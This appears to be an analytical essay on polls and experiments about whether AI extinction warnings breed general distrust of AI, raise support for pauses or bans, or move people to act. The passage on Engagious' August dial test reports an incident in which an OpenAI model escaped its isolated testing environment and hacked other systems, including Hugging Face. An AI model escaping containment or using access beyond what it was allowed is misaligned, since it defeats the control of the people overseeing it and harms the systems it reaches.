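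An extinction warning could do more damage than the energy complaint because it is more frightening. But it could also do less, because the energy complaint gives people a more direct reason to stop using chatbots. Each query uses some power, whereas asking for a recipe doesn't obviously bring extinction closer.

### Warnings about jobs

Huang and Sacks treat extinction and unemployment as parts of the same gloomy story. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested the unemployment part alone. They ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician who warned that automation and AI would worsen working conditions and destroy jobs, and who promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement,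 a balanced one or nothing. Participants had to answer questions about what they had read correctly before they could continue, so the researchers could be fairly sure they had understood it.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and the pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points. But wanting political intervention is a poor measure of general distrust. The statement did not significantly change people's willingness to sign petitions, including one to protect workers from the technology. It also did not make people significantly more worried about losing their own jobs to it, so they apparently saw a problem for society but not for themselves.

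The effect on policy preferences seems to have faded quickly, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention (P = 0.80). If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 750 people, and the gap between any two had a margin of error of about 5 points. If half of the original 6.7-point effect had survived, a comparison between the pessimistic group and the control group would have missed it about three times in four. An American presidential election and the collapse of the German government also took place between the two surveys, and may have drawn people's attention away from AI.

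### Trust in the chatbot on the screen

Researchers who measure trust itself have mostly used milder warnings. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) showed 862 Germans an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version emphasized progress, and the other emphasized uncertainty, possible harm and the problem of who is accountable. People who read the progress version trusted the AI more. But there was no neutral version for comparison, so the progress version may have raised trust, the other may have lowered it, or both.

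Their second experiment is closer to a test of spillover. Another 868 Germans read about AI and labor shortages, again in an article emphasizing either progress or risk, and then chatted with a bot about an unrelated subject, devices that connect brains to computers. Those who had read about progress were less afraid, and people who were less afraid rated the chatbot more favorably. Fear from one story about AI may therefore affect how people judge a different AI a few minutes later. But the link between fear and ratings is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the articles, not the fear. People who already disliked AI may have been both more fearful and more critical of the chatbot. Silva Luna and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were probably too small to detect small indirect effects.

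In another preregistered study, people who used chatbots received warnings about AI risks during their conversations. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports that they came to see the chatbots' answers as less consistently correct. Their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, with an adjusted P value of 1.000. This does not prove that the warnings had no effect on trust, because the adjustment multiplies P values and caps them at 1, so the raw value may be a good deal lower. The pattern is sensible, since a person can check a chatbot's answers more carefully and still go on using it.

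### One opinion of AI, or several?

Warnings about extinction should easily make people think worse of AI as a whole if people have a single attitude to AI that affects all their other views of it. The best evidence that they do is an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, described by Travis M. in *Study Report*, from Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions. Participants rated their concern, from 0 to 4, about 16 possible problems, including misinformation, plagiarism, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems themselves. People who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about all the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for sets of answers that rise and fall together, found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

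When Hoes and Gilardi ran a factor analysis on their own questions, however, existential and immediate risks came out as two separate factors. The results are compatible, because two kinds of worry can be distinct and still be correlated. A shared factor can also arise simply because some people give high ratings on every question. Even if the worries are correlated, raising one won't necessarily raise the others.

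The Clearer Thinking survey could have tested this more directly. Participants rated their general concern about AI, for their own lives and for society, both before and after they read about the 16 problems. Beforehand, 55% were highly concerned about society and 35% about their own lives, but the report doesn't include how those ratings changed. Even a rise would have been hard to attribute to the extinction warning, since every participant read about all 16 problems.

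About half the survey's participants, chosen at random, read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The long description of superintelligence ended with the possible "end of all life on earth". Average concern across the 16 problems was 0.14 points higher among those who read the long versions, but the difference was not significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference.

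The survey was too small to support that conclusion. Three-quarters of participants had average scores above 2, and the median was 2.63, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.93 if the scores roughly followed a bell curve. With groups of 200 and 203 people, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.04 to +0.32. A rise of 0.3 points would matter, since it is equivalent to three in ten people becoming one step more worried about everything on the list. The comparison also doesn't cover people who had read no warnings at all, because both groups read the definitions.

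### The missing experiment

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they show people an extinction warning by itself and then ask whether they would still want AI to help with a scan, translate a letter or search for new drugs. In one study that comes close, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned people before and after a Harvard University event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Afterwards, the median estimate among all 89 people who completed both surveys was 70%.

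Few experiments can offer such a strong warning or an audience that listens for so long. But the questions covered only the probability of catastrophe, people's confidence in their estimates and how much priority the problem deserved. Two more questions, about trust in today's chatbots and about medical AI, would have made the event useful evidence on spillover. It still would not have been an experiment, because it had no control group, and people who attend such a talk are hardly typical.

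A proper test would have to be large. Suppose 40% of the control group would refuse AI help with a scan, and researchers want to show that an extinction warning changes this by less than 3 percentage points. If the warning has no effect, they need about 4,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that any change is below this limit. Testing a second message, about lost jobs, would require another 4,600. The researchers should also contact everyone again a month or two later, when many will have dropped out. That is expensive for an academic survey, but not for a chip maker that thinks these warnings drive away customers or a campaign that needs to know whether they drive away allies.

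## Do the warnings lead people to want rules, a pause or an end to AI?

After showing people extinction warnings, researchers have often asked for their views on AI policy, but rarely for their views on using AI in medical scans. What people want rules to cover is better evidence of general distrust than whether they want rules. A selective policy restricts only dangerous systems, while a general policy restricts AI of every kind. If a warning makes people want a general policy, their fear has probably spread beyond the systems the warning described.

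| Demand | What it would stop | What a rise after a warning would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an agency, as for new drugs | Systems that fail the checks | Fits containment and spillover alike |
| Pause on systems beyond today's most powerful | New frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones | Fits containment and spillover alike |
| Ban on AI smarter than humans | Superintelligence | Fits containment and spillover alike |
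| Slower development of AI in general | Some improvements to useful AI too | Weak sign of spillover |
| End to all AI | Everything, including help with scans | Strong sign of spillover |

Support for the first three doesn't show whether people distrust AI in general, because someone who had turned against all AI would presumably support them too. Researchers also need to ask about the last two.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used separate sets of statements to measure support for slowing AI development and support for banning advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans. It rightly treats bans as the stronger kind of regulation, but support for a slowdown is a better sign of whether distrust has spread to AI in general. A ban on AI smarter than humans wouldn't affect a program that reads medical scans, whereas a general slowdown might delay a better one.

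### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

A master's student at the University of Oxford ran the experiment most directly relevant to these demands. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

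The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the fearful article's readers rated the extinction risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If each group had 300 people, those percentages represent about 27 readers and six people in the control group, and the gap of 7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. So the effect is real, but more than nine in ten readers of the fearful article still chose a rating below "extremely high".

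Participants then answered two policy questions, one of which asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. But the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant. With 300 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.23 standard deviations, so the hopeful article may have a modest advantage over the other two or none.

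The other question was about a six-month pause on certain AI development, and the fearful article had the strongest effect on the answers. People who felt more afraid after reading were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. A reader who thinks researchers are solving the problem has less reason to want them to stop. But these are only correlations, and people who already favored a pause may have been more prone to feel afraid. The student also asked readers to interpret the study with caution because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

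Both policies are selective. The FDA approves safe drugs as well as blocking unsafe ones, and a pause on certain development would have left existing chatbots running. The experiment is therefore good evidence that extinction warnings increase support for controlling AI, but it can't show whether they also make people want less AI overall.

Other bad news about AI also tends to make people want someone to deal with the problem. In the experiments by Battiston and colleagues and by Brodeur and colleagues, a warning about jobs raised demand for political intervention, and a paragraph about electricity seems to have raised support for environmental rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a correlation that fits this when it asked people to choose between hypothetical regulatory schemes. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity leaned more strongly toward schemes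 that put safety ahead of innovation. Their preferences about the mode and level of regulation differed less from other people's.

### The first tests of news stories

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, tested extinction warnings before most academics did. Its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes surveys of 500 American and Dutch adults, who each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Many of those who became more aware of the risk favored a government role in regulating AI, but support for military involvement in developing it didn't rise.

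In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with new stories, each shown to about 50 Americans, and added questions about a pause. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports the average answers before and after people saw the stories.

| Question | Yes before | Yes after | No before | No after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI labs pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months? | 24% | 39% | 39% | 27% |
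| If they don't, should the US government impose a pause? | 22% | 35% | 44% | 31% |

The remaining participants answered "Maybe". GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time, so these questions were also about frontier systems, not AI in general.

These shifts are large for a single news item, but some of the items also argued for a pause. The CNN item was about "why A.I. experiments must be paused", and the CNBC one explained why AI "needs a six-month pause". Those two produced the highest support for a pause by the labs, at 54% each, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Participants who watched a professor argue for a pause may have supported one because the proposal persuaded them, rather than because the prospect of extinction frightened them. The result for the most alarming item is consistent with this. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-Risk in the News*, a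 Time essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, raised the average extinction estimate the most, by 11 points, but did not produce the highest support for a pause.

The tests had no control group. That matters less than usual for ruling out other causes, because very little else happens to a person in the minutes between two sets of questions. But people who answer a question, watch a frightening video and then see the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. The sample was also unusual. One commenter pointed out that 74% of the people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and advised against generalizing without reweighting the data. The group replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change, which is true but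 doesn't make the sample representative.

The problem of guessing is worse in a pilot study from *Effective AI Outreach* by Wilson, who argues that only a mass movement can make advanced AI safe. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk and asked them directly whether it had changed their views. About 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. But they could choose among three degrees of "more supportive" and only one of "less supportive", he hadn't recorded their views beforehand, and 20 of them were his friends and relatives. The result therefore mostly shows that readers were willing to say the text had worked.

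### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied gave its audience far more than a three-minute text. In March 2026 Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with Kestin for another 35 and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Before and after the event, attendees anonymously estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

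Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move between the midpoints of those ranges. The size of the change depended on how much people said they already knew.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
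|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people who each seem to have moved down one range, so it gives no reason to think that knowledge protects people from the argument. The 60% among near-beginners is stronger evidence, because it represents nine people out of 15 and nobody in that group moved the other way. But attendees rated their prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard an hour of new arguments might well have concluded that they had known little beforehand, while those who had heard nothing new might have rated themselves more highly. This could produce part of the pattern in the table.

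The audience had chosen to come, and 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for more people to agree. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. After the talk, 96% of the audience agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results, and some of them may have left early because the talk didn't impress them. Soares was also measuring the persuasiveness of his own talk, although anonymous answers probably reduced the pressure to please him.

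The survey had no questions about useful AI, and its closest item to policy was the global-priority statement. That statement didn't mention rules or a pause, and people can agree with it while wanting AI companies to carry on, but with more safety research. For the probability question, respondents had to assume that the companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone who thought regulation would solve the problem could still give a high number.

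### Frontier systems or AI in general?

The Oxford student borrowed both policy questions from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023. Rethink Priorities asked about pausing only certain kinds of AI research and worded the question to avoid suggesting an answer. YouGov had earlier told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" had signed and added that others disagreed. It estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause and 25% opposed one, whereas YouGov's versions had found 58% to 61% in favor.

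The Existential Risk Observatory asked about much the same pause in the same month, on the same website, and only 24% said yes before seeing any news. It offered "Maybe" as an answer, which 37% chose, and, unlike Rethink Priorities, it didn't weight its sample to match the population. The 27-point gap between the two surveys is bigger than the 15-point change that the news items produced. Comparing support for a frontier pause in one survey with support for a general slowdown in another can therefore mislead.

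National polls show no obvious gap between support for pausing the most powerful AI and concern about the pace of AI in general. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% of Americans in August 2025 favored a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% in October 2026 thought AI in general was developing too fast. But people can think this without wanting AI to end, and the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans wanted to slow AI's development, not stop it. Some polls can't separate support for an AI pause from support for a ban on superintelligence. The bill in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), for example, combined the two.

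The Rethink Priorities poll shows that people can want a pause without thinking badly of AI as a whole. Only 31% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good. Even if all of them supported the pause, about 20% of adults must have supported it without expecting net harm. FDA-style regulation had 70% support, so at least 39% of adults favored it without expecting net harm. Still, people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, so general opinions of AI influence answers about particular systems.

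Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Only 21% chose the same ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, which 66% preferred. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That statement covers fewer systems than the ban, but voters also saw it without an alternative, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements presented alone.

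Voters responded the same way to local data centers, which also run everyday kinds of AI. A ban on them had 57% support when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included safeguards. Many voters evidently choose a ban because they dislike the unregulated option more. Unless a future experiment also offers its readers strict rules, a rise in support for stopping AI after an extinction warning won't show that they want AI to end.

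## Which warnings move people to act, and where does extinction rank?

Extinction came last in two tests by campaigners, in October 2025 and March 2026, of which complaints about AI make people willing to act. Campaigners have begun running such tests because telling a pollster that you favor a ban takes less time than writing to your senator or attending a public meeting.

These results seem to count against Huang's complaint that the warnings scare people off AI. If talk of extinction moves people less than talk of jobs, children or the environment, it is a less likely cause of a broad backlash. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who strongly disagrees with the extinction argument, wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that the argument "has largely failed" and that he expected a flood of messages about warfare and the environment instead.

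But a low ranking alone doesn't show that extinction warnings cause little distrust of AI. Their effect could be smaller than that of other warnings and still be large. A warning that doesn't move people to act could still make them distrust AI. And if people hear about extinction often enough, many small effects could add up.

### The best and worst of four messages

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, and the campaign agency Blue State surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

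The researchers used maximum difference scaling, which makes people choose between messages instead of rating each one. Suppose a participant, Dan, sees four messages, about jobs, children, inequality and extinction. He picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Four messages make six pairs, and Dan's two choices settle five of them: jobs beats the other three, and children and inequality both beat extinction. We still don't know whether he finds children or inequality more compelling.

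Dan then gets another random four of the 18 messages, and this continues for 15 rounds in total, so he sees each message about 3.3 times on average. The simplest way to score a message is to count how often he picks it as most compelling, subtract how often he picks it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times he saw it. If an extinction message appears four times and he picks it once as most compelling and three times as least compelling, it scores (1 − 3)/4, or −0.5. Across all participants, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

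Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while participants more often picked those about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least persuasive. Extinction had the lowest average score. Trippenbach and colleagues call extinction the worst theme "across all demographics", but in their own breakdown it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

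The method stops people from giving every alarming message a high score, and the researchers kept the messages similar in length. But three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the mental health average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. Differently worded extinction messages might also have scored higher.

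The larger problem is that a ranking can't show whether any of the messages works. Each round produces one "most" and one "least", so the pluses and minuses always cancel out and some message has to come last. The invented figures below show three ways messages might change the share of people who write to their representative.

| If the messages ... | Jobs | Children | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
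| all work | +12 points | +11 points | +9 points |
| work only on familiar subjects | +3 points | +2 points | 0 points |
| all put people off | −1 point | −2 points | −6 points |

The ranking is the same in all three rows, even though an extinction warning is a strong message in the first, useless in the second and harmful in the third. The researchers would have needed a control group and a measure of what people did next to tell these cases apart. Even the top-ranked theme might not lead many people to attend a meeting, because people in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

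### Eleven arguments and a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Its preregistered trial of March 2026 randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read arguments about AI's harms. The 11 arguments covered harms including algorithmic bias, surveillance and extinction. According to the lab's article on ZNetwork, environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, scoring 100 on the lab's index. Job losses ranked much lower, at 58, and extinction came last, at 14.

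The environment ranked above jobs, which doesn't contradict the American result because none of Seismic's six themes was environmental. In both tests, warnings about jobs mobilized people more than warnings about extinction did.

A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest argument at 100 and scaled the others to it. An extinction score of 14 therefore doesn't mean 14% of readers would act. Suppose zero on the index stood for 20% of people being willing to act. If 100 stood for 24%, the jobs argument would bring the share to 22.3% and the extinction argument to 20.6%, so the arguments would differ by only a few points. If 100 stood for 60%, the shares would be 43.2% and 25.6%, a difference large enough to matter to a campaigner.

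A control group would help to settle this. The ZNetwork article calls the study a randomized controlled trial, but it compares the arguments only with each other and gives no figures for people who read none of them. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund listed petition signing among the outcomes it would measure, and over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. That is better evidence than a promise to act, but AI regulation was popular before anyone read the arguments, so many of these people might have signed anyway.

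The signature results are also less precise than the index makes them look. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal, about 315 people read about extinction. With roughly 26% signing, the gap between any two groups has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Single messages often have smaller effects than that. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

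Anger, not fear or anxiety, was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act. Social Change Lab had expected something like this. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it listed grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious. The link between anger and action is only a correlation, but it makes sense because people usually need someone to blame before they get angry, and it is easier to blame a data center's owner for using up the local water than to blame anyone for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

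### Does a low ranking clear the extinction warnings?

Someone who comes to distrust AI might stop using a chatbot, or refuse to let her clinic use AI on her scans, without ever signing a petition. These tests therefore measure something only loosely related to general distrust.

People aren't always most willing to act on what worries them most. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describe the same lab's finding that AI-enabled warfare causes the greatest concern. The Network concluded that warfare was therefore the most likely to prompt protest, but environmental harm ranked highest for willingness to act. So the subject people are least willing to act on isn't necessarily the one that worries them least.

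A warning's effect on national opinion also depends on how many people hear it. In a hypothetical example, an environmental complaint lowers favorable views of AI by 3 points among the people who hear it and reaches 20% of the public, so it lowers the national figure by 0.6 points. An extinction warning that lowers favorable views by only 1 point but reaches 80% of the public lowers the national figure by 0.8 points. Extinction has in fact had enormous publicity, and campaigners are still adding to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about subjects such as romance novels got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

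Street protests are hard to use as a test because they bring together people with different concerns about AI. The Network called a London march in February 2026 the biggest anti-AI protest ever. The campaign group PauseAI (2026) says it organized the march with Pull the Plug and other organizations that focus on existing harms, so the turnout doesn't show how many people came because they were worried about extinction.

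The rankings are better evidence about what drives organized opposition. Extinction ranked last in both countries, which would be surprising if it were the main reason people join campaigns against AI. Fear of extinction could still contribute to a vaguer dislike of AI.

The rankings may also change what campaigners say. Trippenbach and colleagues think the extinction risk is real, yet they recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children. They hope that public anger over harms such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe. They admit that this anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Ng objects to this way of choosing messages. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but worries about organizations that survey the public to find which messages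 will turn people against AI.

If campaigners who fear superintelligence take the advice, they could increase distrust of ordinary AI without mentioning extinction. Complaints about chatbots harming children give people a direct reason to avoid a product they use today. Sacks would then be partly right about who was spreading distrust, but Huang would be wrong to blame the "end of the world narrative".

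### Present problems first

Both rankings compare warnings with each other, but a campaigner can use several in the same speech. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested this with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these "dial tests", people turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to a recent incident, then to future catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation.

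In the July round, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated testing environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. What they had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible, although they also brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

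This suggests that extinction warnings do poorly partly because people don't believe them, and that a real event can help. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it was true of themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing. It also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious didn't compare its sequence with one that started with extinction, so the order may matter less than the content. Focus groups are good for finding out why people react as they do, but they are too small and involve too much discussion to show how the public would react.

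Participants in the July round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so these people, at least, didn't need the extinction warning to support rules. Engagious also played them an optimistic script, and they didn't believe many of its claims about what AI would do for health, food and the economy. That could be a sign of general distrust, but people can doubt big promises about AI and still want it used for specific tasks, such as checking their medical scans.

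### Why might extinction move people so little?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about death, and they become defensive and dismiss messages that remind them of it. They also underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic to them. And they engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover because nobody has experienced one.

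The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. Their message test showed only which messages people preferred. It didn't keep the subject the same while varying how much a text mentioned death or growth, or how personal it was. But some of the results fit the explanations better than others.

The idea that people avoid thinking about death fits the evidence rather badly. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people on a huge scale, yet messages about them beat those about inequality and mental health. The children's theme did well even though focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves. And if people defensively dismissed extinction warnings, we wouldn't expect readers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments to have rated the danger higher. Trippenbach and colleagues do discuss a precedent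 that is awkward for this idea, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion about nuclear war. They reply that audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That may well be right, but it explains the film's success by personal experience, so avoidance of death adds little to the explanation.

The lack of personal reference is a more promising explanation, since jobs and children are personal concerns. But simple self-interest can't explain the results. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many of them are retired and have grown children. Children were also the second most effective theme among people who aren't parents. The researchers suggest that older people may have been thinking of their grandchildren, so it might be enough for a message to concern someone they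 love.

Even a story about a stranger may move people if it is vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI risks. Every story raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those with statistics. Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference in concern. However, the researchers didn't vary vividness separately, so something else about the stories might have raised both the vividness ratings and the concern. They also measured concern, not action. Extinction is an unusual subject for this technique because it would have eight billion victims, but a writer could still describe what happens to one of them.

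One simpler explanation is that most people think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, as Trippenbach and colleagues note, and it is sensible to put less effort into preventing something you don't expect to happen. People may also not know what they could do about the risk, since city councils don't hold hearings on whether to approve superintelligence. A data center, by contrast, needs a permit, and Seattle residents sent their city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium.

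Social Change Lab's petition could help separate these two explanations, because it gave everyone the same easy way to act. If readers of the extinction argument signed as often as the others, their low willingness to act would probably reflect a lack of opportunities. If they signed less often, disbelief or indifference would be the more likely explanation.

### Would extinction still come last?

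All three tests took place before Coxon's resignation in September 2026, so they can't show whether it changed the ranking. Other insiders had spoken out before Coxon, and Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety since 2023, including a July letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. But this time a senior colleague publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence.

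This could plausibly have moved extinction up the ranking. A warning from somebody who has just quit may be more believable than one from Altman or Musk, who are still building the technology. Coxon also blamed AI companies, which gives people somebody to be angry with. On the other hand, a resignation is only testimony, and in July it took an actual incident to persuade the conservatives in Engagious' groups after testimony had failed. The resignation also didn't give people anything new to do in their own town.

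Seismic could cheaply test whether extinction's last place in 2025 depended on the news of the time by showing the same 18 messages to a new sample. If extinction rose above inequality or mental health, that would be evidence that it did. The new ranking still wouldn't show how many people an extinction warning moves to act. A trial like Social Change Lab's could, if it reported signatures separately for each argument and for people who had read none.

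## What happened to opinion after the warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026, an extinction warning reached much of the American public within a few days. Researchers could not have arranged this, so the polls that followed are the closest thing to a field experiment on the question.

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" that their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His post had 24.1 million views two days later, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with their own warnings. The most specific was Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade,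 which CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported on 9 September. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported both the estimate and Hubinger's statement that current risks were low.

The public also heard replies to the warnings. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and he was soon calling such fears a hoax. The Guardian included skeptics alongside the warnings, one of whom called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. Participants in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi read five alarming headlines and no rebuttals, so their exposure was more one-sided than the public's, though much smaller.

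### Polls from the first three weeks

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the main results, which have a margin of error of 2.2 points. Of those surveyed, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

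*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) both described this result as fear. But Public First had asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it. Ruth, the invented respondent who thinks superintelligence will probably end badly but is too busy to worry about it, would be among the 63%.

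Public First also asked what should happen next. About 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. People who like today's chatbots but fear their successors could choose the pause, as could people who detest AI, because the question offered no stronger option. The 48% therefore includes, in unknown proportions, people who distrust only future systems and people who distrust AI in general.

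The timing also makes this result harder to interpret. On 12 September, the day before the interviews began, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. Some respondents may have favored a pause because industry leaders had just asked for something similar. Even so, 48% is slightly below the 51% support for a pause that Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023, although that survey asked about a specific six-month proposal and didn't mention the benefits of continuing development.

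In the CBS News poll of 18 September, Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and were more pessimistic than optimistic overall. Many respondents probably feared rogue AI while also hoping that AI would be useful.

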